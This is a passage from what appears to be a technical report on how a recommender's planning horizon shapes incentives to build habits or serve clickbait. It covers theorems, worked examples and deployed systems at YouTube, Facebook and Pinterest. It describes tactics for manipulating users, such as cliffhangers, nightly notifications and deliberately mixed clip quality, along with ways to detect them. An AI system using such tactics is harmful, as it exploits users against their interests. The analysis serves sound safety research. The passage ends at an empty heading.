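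If every minute of use adds equally to the stock, the clip that holds the user longest today also builds the most habit, and a recommender at any γ in the table will pick it. The horizon changes the choice only when building more habit means giving up some viewing time now. For example, clip A would hold the user for 10 minutes, while clip B breaks off at a cliffhanger and holds them for 9, but strengthens the habit as much as 13 ordinary minutes would. Choosing B gives up 1 minute for 3 extra units of stock. Without the feedback, those units are worth about 0.7 minutes at γ = 0.9, so the recommender shows A. At γ = 0.99 they are worth about 1.4 minutes, so it shows B. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.95.

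All this assumes that each step is one day. If a step were a single clip and the user watched a hundred clips a day, the same habit would be worth only about 0.045 per unit of use at γ = 0.99, no more than it would be worth with a two-day horizon.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted a stock of this kind to real logs in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*. They used about a million views by 10,000 volunteers on one short-video platform and a second dataset covering 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. They gave each view a preference score, the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched. In both datasets, earlier viewing in the session strengthened the link between watch time and that score. They estimated that the appeal of watching rose for an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other before fatigue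 set in.

Xu and colleagues call this addiction, but their stock resets every session, and their formula weights the videos so unevenly that one or two make up nearly all of the stock. They also did not measure whether anyone wanted to stop. They found momentum within a session, which a recommender could exploit with a planning horizon of a few minutes. Showing that people form habits that bring them back the next month would take other evidence.

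### Tactics that build a habit

*PrefRec* (2022) presents a recommender that aims to increase how many items users consume per visit and how often they visit, both of which a stronger habit would increase. It uses reinforcement learning because neither outcome is easy to trace to a single recommendation.

Notifications are one way to build a habit. A one-step system sends a notification when the user is most likely to open the app in response. A far-sighted system might send it at the same time every night, even if fewer people respond at first, because a regular cue can make opening the app part of going to bed. A far-sighted system also has a reason to limit how many notifications it sends, because a user who gets too many will turn them off. A one-step system ignores that loss.

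The mix of good and dull clips matters too. Eken and colleagues describe dopamine as a learning signal that reflects reward prediction errors, the differences between what someone expected and what they got. Outcomes that are better than expected reinforce the behaviour that preceded them. If every clip is equally good, the user comes to expect that quality and the surprises stop. If one clip in five is excellent and the user can't tell which, the surprises continue, and a dull stretch is no reason to give up. Eken and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why gambling and online gaming can be so persistent. A one-step ranker always shows the clip with the highest predicted watch time, so it includes dull clips only when its predictions are wrong. Including them on purpose loses watch time now and could increase it only later.

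The order of clips within a session offers a similar choice. A one-step ranker puts its strongest clip first, while a system that plans across the session might save it for when the user is about to leave. Xu and colleagues trained a language model to imitate users' watch times, then simulated sessions re-ordered to balance the categories of video. In the re-ordered sessions, the simulated appeal of watching peaked after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and earlier viewing no longer reinforced later viewing. They recommend such re-ordering to protect teenagers, but add that platforms could use the same simulator to schedule content that retains adults over the long term.

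None of the studies cited here observed a recommender learning any of these tactics. They show only that some actions would reduce engagement now but strengthen a habit.

### Theorem 1

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about this kind of investment in their Theorem 1. In its finite model, the user starts in one cognitive state and can move to only one other, permanently. The recommender can reach a situation where a particular influence action is certain to cause this move. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the influence than the best average available without it, by a fixed margin. Then, whenever the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward influences the user.

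The proof compares the total reward that different policies collect. One policy goes directly to the situation where it can influence the user, does so, and receives a higher average reward from then on. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so the policy gives up a fixed amount of reward on the way. Its later advantage grows in proportion to the horizon, so it eventually exceeds that loss. A finite model has only finitely many fixed rules to compare with this policy, so it outperforms all of them over a single, sufficiently long horizon.

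For example, suppose a user spends 30 minutes a day on an app. The recommender can change what it shows to build a habit. The changes put the user off at first, so use drops to 15 minutes a day for 20 days, then rises to 40. The user spends 20 × 15 = 300 fewer minutes on the app during the drop and 10 more a day afterwards, so it takes another 30 days to make up the loss. Building the habit is therefore optimal for any planning horizon longer than 50 days. With a discount factor, the equivalent condition is a γ above about 0.975 per day, an effective horizon of about 40 days.

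The result also applies to welcome changes, such as turning someone who browses idly into a keen language learner. It doesn't specify how long the horizon must be in general. It also assumes that average reward is higher after the influence, which would need to be shown for an addictive habit.

### Users who recover or quit

Real users can change back. Becker and Murphy note that most American veterans who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam ended their addiction after returning home, though many did not and others turned to alcohol. In their theory, strong addictions end abruptly because small cuts in use quickly lead to further cuts.

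In the example above, suppose that each day there is a 5 per cent chance that the habit breaks and the user returns to 30 minutes. The habit then lasts 20 days on average and adds 200 minutes, fewer than the 300 given up to build it, so it isn't worth building over any horizon. If the daily chance is 2 per cent, the habit lasts 50 days on average and adds 500 minutes, so it is worth building, and the recommender would rebuild it every time it broke. The conclusion of Theorem 1 therefore doesn't require a permanent change, but the habit has to last long enough to make up for the minutes given up.

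Suppose a user with the habit has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of deleting the app for good, while a user without it never leaves. Building the habit then increases total reward for horizons between roughly 52 and 590 days. At longer horizons, the years of ordinary use lost when users leave outweigh the gain. Carroll and colleagues list this pattern among the ways influence can depend on the horizon, and give an example in which influence is optimal only from H = 6 to H = 15. An addiction that ends in burnout is thus a problem at medium horizons. A very long horizon would discourage it because it includes the later losses, just as a moderately long one can discourage clickbait.

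Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, include burnout in a model of engagement. Good recommendations make the user return faster, but heavy use lowers an underlying "interest", and once interest is low, use collapses until interest recovers. Because the collapse comes some time after interest has fallen, current engagement gives little warning of it. In this model, a far-sighted recommender can gain by limiting use, for instance by suggesting breaks. Users may also limit their own use. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who use a platform less when they notice their opinions drifting, and someone who notices a habit forming could do the same.

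The other two assumptions matter less. The theorem treats habit formation as a single switch, whereas real habits grow gradually, but gradual growth produces the same trade-off in the stock model. The theorem also assumes that influence always works. If the 20-day campaign built the habit in only one user in ten and the rest went back to 30 minutes, the average gain would be 1 minute a day and the horizon would have to exceed 320 days. A recommender that could tell early which users were responding would need a much shorter horizon.

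Becker and Murphy's model gives some support to the "no way back" assumption. In the model, a person can have a tipping point, below which use falls to zero and above which it rises to a high, steady level. A temporary push, such as a period of great stress, can move someone above the tipping point, and they stay there after the push ends. A recommender that had pushed a user over the tipping point would get the higher engagement without further investment.

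### Addictive use without a plan

A recommender can cause addictive use without planning for it. If a tired person can't resist a certain kind of clip at midnight, a ranker with H = 1 will show it because it gets the most watch time that night. It will do so again the next night, and the habit grows although it has no value in the ranker's objective. In the stock model, where every minute counts equally towards the habit, a one-step ranker that maximises minutes builds as much habit as any far-sighted system.

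Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulated something close to this. Their user makes decisions in two ways. A "model-free" part learns habits from past rewards, and a "model-based" part plans ahead using an internal picture of the environment. The value the user places on an action is

Q = βQ_MB + (1 − β)Q_MF

so β = 0 means pure habit and β = 1 pure planning. The user moves between healthy, neutral, app-using and after-effect states. The recommender is a bandit, so it doesn't plan ahead, and it relies mostly on the user's recent responses. In the most detailed version it has four options, and long use carries a risk of worse after-effects than short use.

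Bolis and colleagues ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings and counted users as addicted if they were not following the best policy for them. More planning meant fewer addicted users. With β at 0.5, users who updated their plans 50 times per step found the best policy sooner on average than those who updated once. When the researchers hid the healthy state from users by setting the chance of reaching it to zero, many more users were addicted, at both β = 0 and β = 0.5. The bandit learned which of its four options the user found most rewarding, and Bolis and colleagues interpret this as the ability to influence the user towards addiction.

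Their definition of addiction is broad enough to include anyone who hasn't yet learned what is good for them, and it requires neither a growing habit nor a wish to stop. They also didn't compare the bandit with a recommender that plans, so the simulation can't show whether a longer horizon makes overuse worse. It does show users settling into overuse with a recommender that has virtually no planning horizon.

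A recommender needs a longer horizon to discover strategies that give up engagement now to build a habit, such as cliffhangers or nightly notifications. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it needs a longer horizon to discover addiction, but this doesn't hold for all addictive use, because a myopic system would cause some of it by serving whatever is most tempting. Shortening the horizon removes the system's reason to build a habit but doesn't stop it from serving tempting content.

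High usage and user regret don't show whether a recommender builds habits as an investment or only as a by-product, because both explanations predict them. An engineer could instead check whether, given the same user and the same candidate clips, the recommender ever passes over the clip with the highest predicted watch time for one that tends to precede more visits the next week. A system that creates habits only as a by-product never does this. A cleaner test would vary only γ, as suggested earlier for clickbait. If addictive use is a by-product, it should stay about level. If it comes from investment, it should rise once γ passes some threshold, and perhaps fall again at very long horizons if burnout is common.

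Users who are unlikely to stay on the platform, such as people in the last days of a free trial they have already cancelled, could also help show whether a system plans ahead. Building a habit in these users is pointless, so a far-sighted system that can identify them should switch to whatever gets the most engagement today, while a myopic system would treat them like everyone else.

Even a clear rise in return visits at a higher γ could mean either that the feed has become better or that it has become harder to resist. To tell which, the platform could offer users in every group a daily limit that is hard to override. Take-up of the limit should rise along with visits if the longer horizon made the feed harder to resist, and stay flat or fall if it made the feed better.

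## What changing the horizon does when both are possible

Researchers disagree about whether a recommender should have a longer or shorter planning horizon. Some advise keeping it myopic, so that it gains nothing from changing its users. Others have shown that a system can gain from changing its users even if it makes only one decision. Minmin Chen's talk about YouTube, described earlier, suggests that a longer horizon can remove clickbait. Carroll and colleagues try to reconcile these views by separating three effects that changing the horizon can have.

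### The case for looking one step ahead

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning users' tastes better or by making the users more predictable, for instance by driving away the ones whose clicks are hard to predict. Changes to the users take effect after the current recommendation and can improve only later scores, so a learner that counts only the current score has no incentive to cause them.

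Other work supports this advice. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), optimising over long horizons can give a system more opportunities for manipulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues warn that systems trained over long horizons will have direct incentives to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

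Krueger and colleagues are more cautious about myopia than the advice to shorten the horizon suggests. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. Myopia hides the incentive to change users but leaves it in place, and a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it. They also describe myopia as "non-trivial to implement". Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" differently, for what is optimal under a given objective and horizon. If encouraging a habit would lower reward now but raise it next month, a one-step recommender has a hidden incentive to do so by Krueger and colleagues' definition, and no incentive by Carroll and colleagues'.

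### How long is one decision?

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a recommender's situation as a causal diagram. One arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to clicks, which are the reward. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to the reward. The user's opinions lie on such a path, so the diagram allows an incentive to control them. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender may get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

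Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use a similar one-decision diagram in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They treat users' preferences as "delicate", meaning that designers would struggle to define a reward for them and that deliberate manipulation could easily do harm.

These diagrams conflict with the case for myopia less than they seem to. Krueger and colleagues assume that the user changes after the system collects its reward, while Everitt and colleagues place the change before the reward. In Everitt and colleagues' example, the recommender chooses a series of posts, and they note that a single decision can stand for choosing an entire policy, so one decision could cover a whole evening of scrolling. If a step is a single clip, most of its emotional effect will show up in the user's response to later clips, which a recommender with H = 1 ignores. The theorem also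 shows only that an incentive can exist, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives.

Researchers have also criticised short horizons. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the SlateQ method, objects that most practical recommenders estimate immediate engagement and ignore the long-term effects on users' behaviour. If those effects are bad, ignoring them contributes to the problem.

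### Three effects of a longer horizon

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If teaching someone a difficult idea or manipulating their preferences takes at least 30 steps, a system that trains on 10-step episodes can't do either during training.

This holds strictly only when H is the length of an episode. In a live feed, a recommender with H = 1 keeps choosing clips, and the user may have changed a great deal after thirty of them, even though the recommender chose none of them to bring about that change.

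A longer horizon can also make slow influence worthwhile, because the system has more time to recover the reward it gives up while influencing the user. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which slow influence is always worthwhile once the horizon is long enough.

Finally, a longer horizon can discourage clickbait because it penalizes the system for delayed harm, if that harm eventually lowers the reward.

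The last two effects come from the same calculation, a running total of the reward at each step if the system influences the user minus the reward if it doesn't. Influence earns more reward over a horizon of H steps if the total after H steps is above zero. In the earlier clickbait example, the differences are +2, −6, −6 and so on, so the total is 2, then −4, then −10. In the 20-day habit-building campaign, the differences are −15 minutes a day for 20 days and +10 a day after that, so the total stays negative until day 50. A long enough horizon therefore removes the advantage of influence in the clickbait example and creates one in the habit example.

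### From impossible to optimal

At any horizon, a given kind of influence is either impossible, possible but not optimal, or optimal. According to Carroll and colleagues, influence that has become possible stays possible as the horizon grows, but it can move back and forth between optimal and not optimal.

| Status as the horizon grows | Example |
|---|---|
| Optimal, then not optimal | Clickbait that costs the platform the user's trust |
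| Impossible, then not optimal, then optimal | A lasting habit that takes time and engagement to build |
| Impossible, then not optimal, then optimal, then not optimal | A habit that ends in burnout |
| Optimal at every horizon | A tempting clip that wins the most watch time tonight and also builds a habit |

Carroll and colleagues expect many kinds of influence to follow the second sequence, from impossible, to possible but not optimal, to optimal. Addiction would follow it if building the habit lowers engagement at first and the habit then lasts. A myopic ranker can also cause addictive use by serving whatever is most tempting. That kind belongs in the last row, and no choice of horizon removes it.

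They list twelve sequences of up to four stages and present the list as complete, but their rules allow a few more, including one that goes from optimal to not optimal and back again. A misleading video could follow this sequence if it won extra clicks today, put people off for a week and left them with a lasting habit of checking the app. With a longer horizon, the system would stop recommending the video, and with a still longer one, it would recommend it again.

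Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and not optimal at any even one. Influence earns 1 at every step, while leaving the user alone earns a small fraction of a point at the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. They consider such cases very unlikely in practice, but this one shows that a sufficiently long horizon does not always settle whether influence is optimal.

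### Influence that pays only at medium horizons

One of their worked examples goes through all three statuses. The system commits at the start either to leaving the user alone, which earns 1 per step, or to influencing them. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, because the user dislikes it and hasn't changed yet. Once the user has changed, it earns 9, then one point less at each later step.

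| H | Total if left alone | Total if influenced | Status of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Impossible: the user hasn't changed yet |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Not optimal |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Not optimal |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Optimal |
| 11 | 11 | 25 | Optimal |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Optimal |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Not optimal |

Beyond two steps, the total from influence is −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41. It exceeds H, the total from leaving the user alone, from H = 6 to H = 15. (A summary table in the paper gives the changed user's rewards as one point lower at each step. With those figures, influence would be strictly better only from H = 7 to H = 12.)

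The advantage of influence peaks at 14 points, at H = 10 and H = 11. From the twelfth step on, an influenced user yields fewer points per step than an undisturbed one, but influence remains optimal for horizons up to 15 because of the earlier gains. A system with H = 15 would therefore follow a plan whose last few steps yield less than if it had left the user alone.

With a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, influence is never optimal in this example. The discounted value of a plan is a weighted average of its totals over every possible horizon, where each extra step multiplies the weight by γ. Influence produces a gain only for horizons from H = 6 to H = 15, and discounting averages that gain with the losses at shorter and longer horizons. The losses outweigh the gain for every γ. At γ = 0.8, which is close to the best case for influence, influence is worth −2 and leaving the user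 alone is worth 5. An engineer who tested only fixed horizons could therefore find a danger that a discounted system would not have. If the gains were larger or lasted longer, influence could be optimal under discounting too.

### Trading clickbait for addiction

Each example so far has involved only one kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues discuss the trade-off between clickbait and addiction in an appendix, using a diagram they label hypothetical. The trade-off works in both directions, since a platform that shortens the horizon to prevent addiction may bring clickbait back.

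The diagram illustrates a possibility and isn't based on data. Carroll and colleagues don't provide a model that contains both strategies or estimate the horizon at which either becomes or stops being optimal. They write that many empirical questions remain about whether current recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. The diagram also leaves open whether neither strategy is optimal at some intermediate horizon.

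The example below is this report's own, and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. At each step, a recommender can show plain content, clickbait or habit-building content.

- Plain content earns 5 and leaves the user as they were.
- Clickbait earns 8 once. The user is then disillusioned, and every later step earns 1.
- Habit-building content earns 3. After three such steps the user has a habit, and every later step earns 9.

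Suppose the recommender replans after every step. The table compares three plans: showing clickbait immediately, building the habit immediately, and the best plan that starts with plain content. From H = 2 to H = 6, the third plan shows clickbait only at the last step. At H = 10, it shows plain content once and then builds the habit.

| H | Plain content first | Clickbait now | Habit now | What the recommender shows |
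|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | Clickbait |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 6 | Plain content |
| 3 | 18 | 10 | 9 | Plain content |
| 4 | 23 | 11 | 18 | Plain content |
| 5 | 28 | 12 | 27 | Plain content |
| 6 | 33 | 13 | 36 | Habit-building content |
| 10 | 68 | 17 | 72 | Habit-building content |

From H = 2 to H = 5, the recommender keeps postponing clickbait, as in the earlier example, so the user sees only plain content. At H = 6, it starts building the habit and continues until the habit is formed, because each step reduces the investment still needed.

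The platform cannot tell from its engagement figures that it has left the safe range. Over 100 steps, total engagement is 107 with H = 1, 500 with H = 5 and 882 with H = 6. An engineer who lengthens the horizon one step at a time and judges the results only by total engagement will see a large improvement when clickbait disappears and another when habit-building begins.

With a discount factor, each strategy can be expressed as an average reward per step, weighted by γ:

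plain content: 5

clickbait: 8 − 7γ

habit-building: 3 + 6γ³

Plain content beats clickbait when γ is above 3/7 (about 0.43), and it beats habit-building when γ³ is below 1/3 (γ below about 0.69). The safe range is therefore an effective horizon of about 1.8 to 3.3 steps. The upper end is below H = 5 partly because discounting gives some weight to rewards well beyond the effective horizon, and those rewards favour the habit.

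### When no safe horizon exists

Now suppose that a single habit-building step is enough and that every later step earns 11. At H = 1 the recommender still shows clickbait, which earns 8. At H = 2, building the habit earns 3 + 11 = 14, while plain content followed by clickbait earns 13. Lengthening the horizon therefore moves the recommender straight from clickbait to habit-building, and the habit's lead grows at longer horizons. Discounting doesn't make plain content the best choice either, because it would need a γ above 0.43 to beat clickbait and below 0.25 to beat the habit. The recommender shows clickbait when γ is below 1/3 and builds the habit when it is above.

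In an intermediate case, one step is enough to build the habit, but later steps earn 9. A replanning recommender with H = 2 then shows plain content because 13 beats 12, although no discount factor would lead it to do so. This safety is fragile because the recommender avoids clickbait only by repeatedly postponing it.

More generally, let p be the reward for plain content, c the one-off reward for clickbait and d the reward per step after disillusionment. Let h be the reward for each of k habit-building steps and b the reward per step once the habit exists. If clickbait pays more than plain content at first and less later, and the habit does the reverse, some discount factor selects plain content when

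(c − p) / (c − d) < ((p − h) / (b − h))^(1/k)

The left side is the γ at which clickbait stops raising the discounted return, and the right side is the γ at which the habit starts to raise it. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the original example at a time.

| Change to the example | Clickbait stops paying above γ = | Habit starts to pay above γ = | Safe range? |
|---|---|---|---|
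| None | 0.43 | 0.69 | Yes |
| The habit takes 10 steps to build | 0.43 | 0.90 | Yes, and wider |
| Habit-building steps earn 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.48 | Barely |
| Steps after clickbait earn 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | No |

A safe range of horizons is more likely if clickbait quickly causes a large drop in engagement, and if building a habit is slow and means giving up a lot of engagement first. The range disappears if users forgive clickbait or become hooked easily. It also disappears if habit-building content is as engaging as plain content from the start, because the recommender then gives up no engagement to build the habit.

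Real platforms may not have a comfortable margin. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that slow changes in users take 10,000 to 100,000 steps, or 100 days to almost three years for someone who watches 100 clips a day. If disillusionment with clickbait takes that long, a horizon long enough to include its effects would also be long enough to favor the 20-day campaign in the earlier example, which produced a net gain after 50 days. If users instead stop trusting titles after one bad video, a wide range of horizons would discourage clickbait without favoring the campaign. None of the studies cited so far measures, for the same users, both how long disillusionment takes and how long such a campaign takes to produce a net gain.

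A platform that uses one discount factor for everyone may have no safe value, even if a safe range exists for each user. Suppose most users are like the one in the original example, but a second group never forms habits and forgives clickbait, so that later steps earn 4. Protecting the second group from clickbait requires a γ above 0.75, but at those values the recommender would build habits in the first group.

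The two harms can also occur together. In the original example, a user with a habit never sees clickbait because it would earn less than the 9 they already bring in. But someone who opens the app automatically may put up with misleading titles that would drive away a casual user. If clickbait earned 10 per step from a user with a habit and no longer lowered later rewards, the recommender would build the habit and then serve clickbait indefinitely. It would start building the habit at H = 5 instead of H = 6. Lengthening the horizon would then first remove clickbait and, with further increases, bring it back along with the habit.

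All of this assumes that the platform tries to reduce clickbait only by changing the horizon. It could also change the reward, for example from clicks to watch time. If that lowered the reward for clickbait from 8 to 4, plain content would be optimal at H = 1 and at every γ below 0.69. The platform could then keep a short horizon and avoid both clickbait and deliberate habit-building, though it might still serve content that users find too tempting.

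## How far ahead deployed recommenders plan

The habit-building campaign in the earlier example reduced use of the platform for 20 days, and it was worthwhile only for a system with an effective horizon of about 40 days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any real recommender plans that far ahead. Companies that publish papers about their systems describe the reward and the training method, but readers have to work out the horizon in days themselves.

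### YouTube's videos and Facebook's notifications

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learner that YouTube used in production. (Minmin Chen, the lead author, also gave the talk on clickbait mentioned earlier.) The learner is a candidate generator, the part of a recommender that picks a shortlist from millions of videos. Each step is one recommendation. The reward comes from behaviour such as clicks and watch time, and each recommendation gets credit for the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow it in the logged sequence. The discounting is meant to reduce noise in training, but it also shortens the horizon.

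The way the system assigns credit also limits what it can learn in one round of training. The later rewards in a log depend on later recommendations, which came from an older version of the software or a different recommender. To correct for this fully, the engineers would have to divide the new policy's probability of making each logged recommendation by the old policy's, then multiply these ratios across the current step and every later one. Such products can become enormous, so Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current step. The learner therefore estimates, roughly, how much reward follows if it picks this video and the old policy picks the rest. It can't discover a plan that needs several coordinated choices in a single round, but YouTube retrained on fresh logs every few hours, and repeated rounds can build up such a plan.

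Chen and colleagues report that live experiments on YouTube showed gains in "long term satisfaction", with clicks and watch time as indicators. The experiments tested the corrections and the value of exploration, not whether a longer horizon beats a shorter one. Google also ran a large-scale trial of its SlateQ method, described earlier, on YouTube in this period.

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide when to send people push notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the software behind it and reports that its models outperformed and replaced supervised learning systems at the company. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the reward depended on people's activity on Facebook and the number of notifications sent, the latter presumably as a penalty. In an A/B test, which compared the old and new systems on separate groups of users,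 the new system at first performed about as well as the old one, then outperformed it as it retrained every day on the results of its own decisions.

That test doesn't show that looking ahead caused the gain, because the new system differed from the old one in other ways, including the data it learned from. A version with γ = 0, retrained daily in the same way, would have isolated the effect of the horizon.

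Horizon includes a tool that lets engineers check, before training, whether any feature of the state both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward. If no feature does, Gauci and colleagues treat the task as a bandit problem, in which planning gains nothing. When a task passes, the system's actions change something that matters for reward, which in a notification system may well be the user.

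### Steps per day

A video feed may make a hundred choices for a user in a day, while a notification system makes perhaps two. The same discount factor therefore gives them very different horizons in days. The table uses the 1/(1−γ) rule and invented but plausible rates of use.

| One step | Steps per day | Reach at γ = 0.9 | Reach at γ = 0.99 | γ needed to reach 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short clip | 100 | A tenth of a day's use | 1 day | 0.99975 |
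| A music track | 20 | Half a day's use | 5 days | 0.99875 |
| A notification | 2 | 5 days | 50 days | 0.9875 |
| A day of use | 1 | 10 days | 100 days | 0.975 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a video feed has a planning horizon of about a day, which is far too short for the 20-day campaign to be worthwhile. A notification system with the same γ has a horizon of 50 days, which is long enough.

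Two features of Horizon make it easier to plan far ahead. It can record the time between steps, so engineers can account for uneven gaps between notifications. Several of its algorithms also learn from pairs of consecutive steps, using the estimated value of the next state in place of all later rewards. An action can then get credit for rewards on later days, as long as the log links those days into one sequence. If Facebook's notification system worked this way with a γ close to 0.99, it had a longer horizon than a typical video feed and also controlled the notifications, a cue that can make opening an app habitual.

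### A music recommender with a half-hour horizon

Recent work doesn't necessarily look further ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender at the Russian company AI VK, trained to maximise reward over a listening session. Each step is one track. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track played, so a like is worth as much as ten tracks played to the end.

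The music recommender uses a discount factor γ of 0.9. If a track lasts three and a half minutes, the effective horizon is 35 minutes, and 95 per cent of the weight on rewards falls within the next hour and 40 minutes. Raising γ would not extend the horizon to days, because the training sequences are also short. Each is an unbroken run of recommended tracks that ends when the listener looks for a song on their own.

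Matveev and colleagues keep more of the later ratios than Chen and colleagues do, which lets the learner evaluate several coordinated choices at once. In offline tests on Yambda-5B, a public set of listening logs, their system scored higher on estimated session reward than models trained to predict the next track. They also tried planning at the moment of recommendation. A second model simulates how the listener would respond to several possible continuations, and the system plays the track with the highest predicted total. More simulation raised the predicted totals, so engineers can lengthen a recommender's horizon without retraining it.

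A recommender can also use reinforcement learning without planning far ahead. Matveev and colleagues say that two deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to align their recommendations with a separate ranking model, not to optimise long-term reward. If that ranking model scores only the next click, the recommender plans no further ahead than any other click ranker.

### Pinterest's rabbit holes

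Pinterest has avoided reinforcement learning algorithms but trains its rankers on what users do later. Its users browse images called Pins. Tapping a Pin enlarges it and leads to related Pins, and the company calls a chain of such taps a "rabbit hole".

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reward a recommendation for the user actions that follow it. Saves, downloads and screenshots have a positive value, and most other actions have none. The reward is the discounted sum of these values up to the end of the session. The ranker learns to predict this reward from past sessions, just as it learns to predict whether someone will immediately tap or save a Pin. It then ranks Pins by a weighted sum of all its predictions.

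Wang and colleagues added two other kinds of reward. One penalises Pins people open and abandon within about a second, much as watch time penalises videos people leave early. The other gives extra weight in training to Pins people engage with outside their established interests.

Sessions are short. A user who has just enlarged and saved a Pin on the home feed averages 7.8 more feed views before leaving, compared with 4.45 for a user who has only reached the feed. The session reward therefore covers minutes of use, or at most the rest of one sitting.

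However, Wang and colleagues chose this reward with a much longer period in mind. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour on a given day that predicted at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 per cent of these light users became that active. Long chains of related Pins and saves were among the best predictors. Light browsing across many topics was positively associated with the increase at first, but the association turned negative once the researchers controlled for how much each person had been shown. After sessions of more than five minutes, the median user came back about 2.2 hours sooner than after shorter ones.

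Wang and colleagues point out that findings like these are observational. People may explore more deeply because they are already starting to like Pinterest. But if deep exploration causes people to return, a ranker that maximises it will turn occasional users into regular ones, even though its reward covers only the current session.

In tests on 1.5 per cent of traffic over three to four weeks, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 per cent and time in the app by 0.10 per cent. Session rewards also raised weekly active users by about 0.1 per cent. Pinterest then extended the method to search, related Pins and notifications. In those tests the control models predicted only immediate engagement, so the results come closer than Facebook's to isolating the effect of looking ahead. In the notifications test, weekly active users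 rose by 0.11 per cent.

These gains are small for any one user, and none of the measures captures whether people were glad to come back. But in a month-long test of the penalty for abandoned Pins, people hid and reported fewer Pins, which suggests that at least this reward improved the feed.

### How retraining builds a plan

Pinterest's ranker predicts a number for each Pin and puts the highest first, without comparing sequences of Pins. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system like this can still end up making the same choices as a long-horizon planner if the number covers later behaviour and the platform keeps retraining the system. Their example is YouTube, which they describe, citing a 2016 paper by Covington and colleagues, as having picked videos one at a time by predicted watch time for the whole session.

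Suppose a user watches two clips in each sitting. They watch an ordinary clip for 5 minutes and part one of a serial for only 3, but once they have seen part one, they watch part two for 12. At first the platform shows ordinary clips, except for a few it picks at random to gather data. The table shows the predicted minutes for the whole sitting after each round of training.

| Round | Ordinary clip first | Part one first | What the new ranker shows |
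|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Ordinary clips, but part two to anyone who has just seen part one |
| 2 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 12 = 15 | Part one, then part two |

In round 1, the ranker rates part one as a bad opening because the old software followed it with an ordinary clip, but it learns that part two is the best clip to show after part one. In round 2, the logs include a few people who saw both parts, so the ranker now predicts a 15-minute sitting when it opens with part one. It starts doing so, losing 2 minutes on the first clip to gain 7 later. A ranker trained only on the minutes each clip is watched would never open with part one, because people watch it for 3 minutes and would watch another clip for 5.

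The general argument has the same two stages. Let Q(s, a) be the expected session total if the system shows item a to a user in state s and the current ranker makes every later choice. The platform trains on its logs to estimate Q, and the new ranker picks the item with the highest Q. Using the new ranker for one choice and the old ranker for the rest cannot lower the expected total. The same is true of each later choice, so the new ranker does at least as well as the old one from every state. The platform deploys it, collects new logs and estimates Q again. When no change to any single choice would raise the expected total, the ranker is the best possible for the whole session.

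Textbooks call this procedure policy iteration. Carroll and colleagues say some practitioners already knew it applied to recommenders, though they themselves had not seen the argument in print. It is the basis for their suggestion that a retrained ranker plans as far ahead as the longest-term metric it predicts. YouTube's REINFORCE system also fits this pattern, because each round of training credits a video with what followed it when an earlier version of the system was choosing the recommendations.

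How far ahead retraining can make a ranker plan depends on what the ranker predicts. If it predicts only how long someone will watch the recommended video, retraining leaves it myopic. If it predicts session watch time, retraining can extend its horizon only to the end of the session, so it still has no incentive to build a habit that brings people back the next day.

With a metric such as "minutes over the next seven days", the seven days start again with every recommendation. On Monday the ranker optimizes minutes through the following Monday, and on Tuesday it optimizes minutes through the following Tuesday. Retraining would still make the ranker account for effects up to a week away. But the proof assumes that all choices optimize the same total, so it no longer guarantees the best policy, and the system could postpone a gain indefinitely, as the replanning recommender did with clickbait.

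Carroll and colleagues also caution that good estimates of Q are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that platforms often filter and re-rank the recommendations afterwards to add variety. They consider it an open question how much these factors weaken a real system's ability to influence people.

### Far-sighted behaviour with γ = 0

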